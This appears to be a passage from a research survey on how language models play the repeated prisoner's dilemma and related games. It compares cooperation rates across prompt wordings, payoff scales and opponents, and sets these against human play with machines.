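How much Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperates in one repeated game may not predict how much it cooperates in another. In the April comparison, it cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, and only 12.5% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. When De Melo and colleagues tested the same model against their generous scripts, it cooperated in 257 of 351 last rounds, or 73%. The two tests differed in the payoffs, the story, the length and the supposed human opponent, so one can't tell which of these differences mattered.

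In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They changed one thing in the prompt at a time and ran 30 games with each version. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt described the players' strategic character plainly, but only 23.0% when it described the same character in more descriptive language. The largest difference in cooperation between any two versions was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. Presenting the game itself in terms of morality or risk had a smaller effect, at most 19.3 points.

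The researchers meant the versions to be equivalent, but a fuller description may have connotations that a plain one lacks. Some of the effect also came from pairing the model with a copy of itself. Against four fixed programs, the same rewording moved GPT-5.2 by an average of only 27 points. When two reciprocating copies play each other, an extra defection by one probably provokes more from the other, so a small change in disposition can greatly change the outcome. DeepSeek V3.2 showed the opposite pattern.

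Other studies point the same way:

- *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models a pre-filled default choice in two social dilemmas. How far they followed it depended more on the wording of that line than on which model was playing.
- *SODE* (2026) encouraged models to think about the long run. A reasoning model then distinguished more sharply between different kinds of opponent, with its score on this measure rising from 0.53 to 0.80, while a model trained mainly to follow instructions hardly changed.
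- In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time under one description of the rules and 65 to 67% under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 59% under all three.

The models can still be extremely regular when the prompt is held fixed, as the last-round results of 90 out of 90 and 0 out of 90 show. It therefore seems better to assign a type to a model together with its prompt than to the model alone.

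### Why the payoffs in a prompt may not be the model's utility

These experiments put a payoff table in the prompt and ask the model to score well on it. If those payoffs were the model's utility function, multiplying them all by ten would leave every best response and every equilibrium the same.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested how the size of the payoffs affects cooperation in five models. Two copies of a model played ten rounds, a number announced in advance, of a game framed as a criminal interrogation, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and collected 10,000 games in five languages. Depending on the factor, xAI's Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 Nano between 44% and 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between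 37% and 45%. As the factor changed, the models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions, so an average over all five would hide much of the effect.

Grok may care about something besides the penalties, or it may care only about them and handle small decimals badly. Its moves can't show which is true, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Either way, humanity can't read the model's utility function off the prompt.

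There is no strong reason to expect the points in a prompt to motivate a model. Developers train models for other purposes, such as giving answers that people find useful, and the points are just more text. Nobody pays the model either. De Melo and colleagues told their models about the same $30 lottery they had offered to people, but the models' results had no consequences. A model that stood to gain or lose something real might play differently.

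Instructions are no more reliable. Han and colleagues told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 and Grok cooperated *more* when told that they were selfish, whatever the size of the penalties. For Qwen3, the difference was 68 points even with the larger penalties. The study doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the game is framed as an interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect is one who talks, but talking counts as defection in this game. If so, the models understood the instruction but applied it to the interrogator instead of the other suspect.

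Most games did not exactly match any of four simple strategies, which included tit for tat and permanent defection. A short list of strategies like humanity's is therefore only an approximation, even when it predicts the next move fairly well.

### Do they recognise the game?

Language models are trained on text that includes a lot about the prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments. A model that recognises the game might repeat advice from that text without working out what the payoffs imply.

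In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), language models played against 240 known strategies with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Games either lasted an announced 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, but the prompt named the game, so it is hard to tell whether they showed skill or memory. The paper also compares how quickly the models and ten people adjusted to a change of strategy, but it contradicts itself about which were faster.

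Hiding a game's name may not do much to keep models from recognizing it. In the investment game of de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 all mentioned tit for tat when explaining their choices, although the game was presented as a story about green and blue projects.

De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game or only recognised it. They kept the story but changed the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the other player did. A model that only recognised a prisoner's dilemma would still play as if betrayal were a risk. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game, while the three newer models always cooperated, so the newer ones were clearly responding to the payoffs. Their ability to reason at length may explain the improvement, but this is less certain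 because they also differed from the older models in size and training.

Humanity could still misjudge a model that recognizes the game. The model may play a textbook exercise as textbooks recommend, but behave quite differently when it has to share a scarce substance with a real partner.

### Comparison with people over 100 rounds

Most of these games last ten or twenty rounds, which is long enough to show whether an agent defects in the last round, but not how play develops over 100 rounds. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) ran 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people. They used five small open models and called the moves blue and yellow. In the prompt, they told the model that there would be many rounds, asked it to act as a person with limited ability to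 calculate, and allowed only a one-letter answer.

People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing, as we would expect if they cooperate partly to secure cooperation later. The models didn't follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87%. Microsoft's Phi did the reverse, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner and 50% with changing ones. With a fixed partner, Llama 3.1 cooperated much more than people did for most of the game and came close to the human rate only at the end. Phi was close to the human rate only between rounds 10 and 20.

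Qwen's perfect record of cooperation leaves its type uncertain. It scored 300 points in both versions, so its partner, another copy of Qwen, must have cooperated every time too. Qwen never had to respond to a defection in those 200 rounds, so it might be an unconditional cooperator, a copier or a grim-trigger player. Gao and Raffo also ran very few games, and models this small may have little in common with the agents that humanity would worry about.

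### How people play against machines

An agent choosing its strategy also needs to estimate how humanity is likely to play, and people treat machines differently from other people. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, a greater chance of meeting a tit-for-tat computer made people cooperate more. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) examines how much people's behavior toward a machine depends on what it does and how much on the fact that it is a machine.

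In one experiment, 1,847 people recruited online each faced one of three kinds of opponent. Some played another participant. Others played an imitator, which picked a person from the first group at random and copied what that person had done in similar situations. The rest played an optimiser, which had learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants played ten repeated games with payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0. They knew which kind of opponent they faced and whether the chance of another round was 40%, 55% or 85%.

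The lower two chances give little reason to cooperate. Someone who thinks that the opponent plays either grim trigger or permanent defection should open with cooperation only if grim trigger has a probability of at least 92% when the chance of another round is 40%. The figure is 56% when that chance is 55%, and 14% when it is 85%. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, leaving out their first three games:

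| Chance of another round | Against a person | Against the imitator | Against the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 55% | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 85% | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator behaved like a person, so the 11 to 23 point drop between the first two columns comes from participants knowing that it was a machine. The instructions didn't explain what would happen to a machine's winnings, and participants may have assumed that nobody would get them. Many people also care a little about a human partner. But a round of mutual cooperation paid each person only nine pence, and some people might be more careful, or more ruthless, with larger sums.

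At the lower two chances, the optimiser never opened with cooperation, and people learned to defect against it. At 85%, it always opened with cooperation, but people still cooperated with it less than with one another. This earned them an average of 87 points per round, against the optimiser's 56. The optimiser had trained against the imitator, whose moves came from people who knew they were playing other people, so its strategy was suited to more cooperation than a machine would get.
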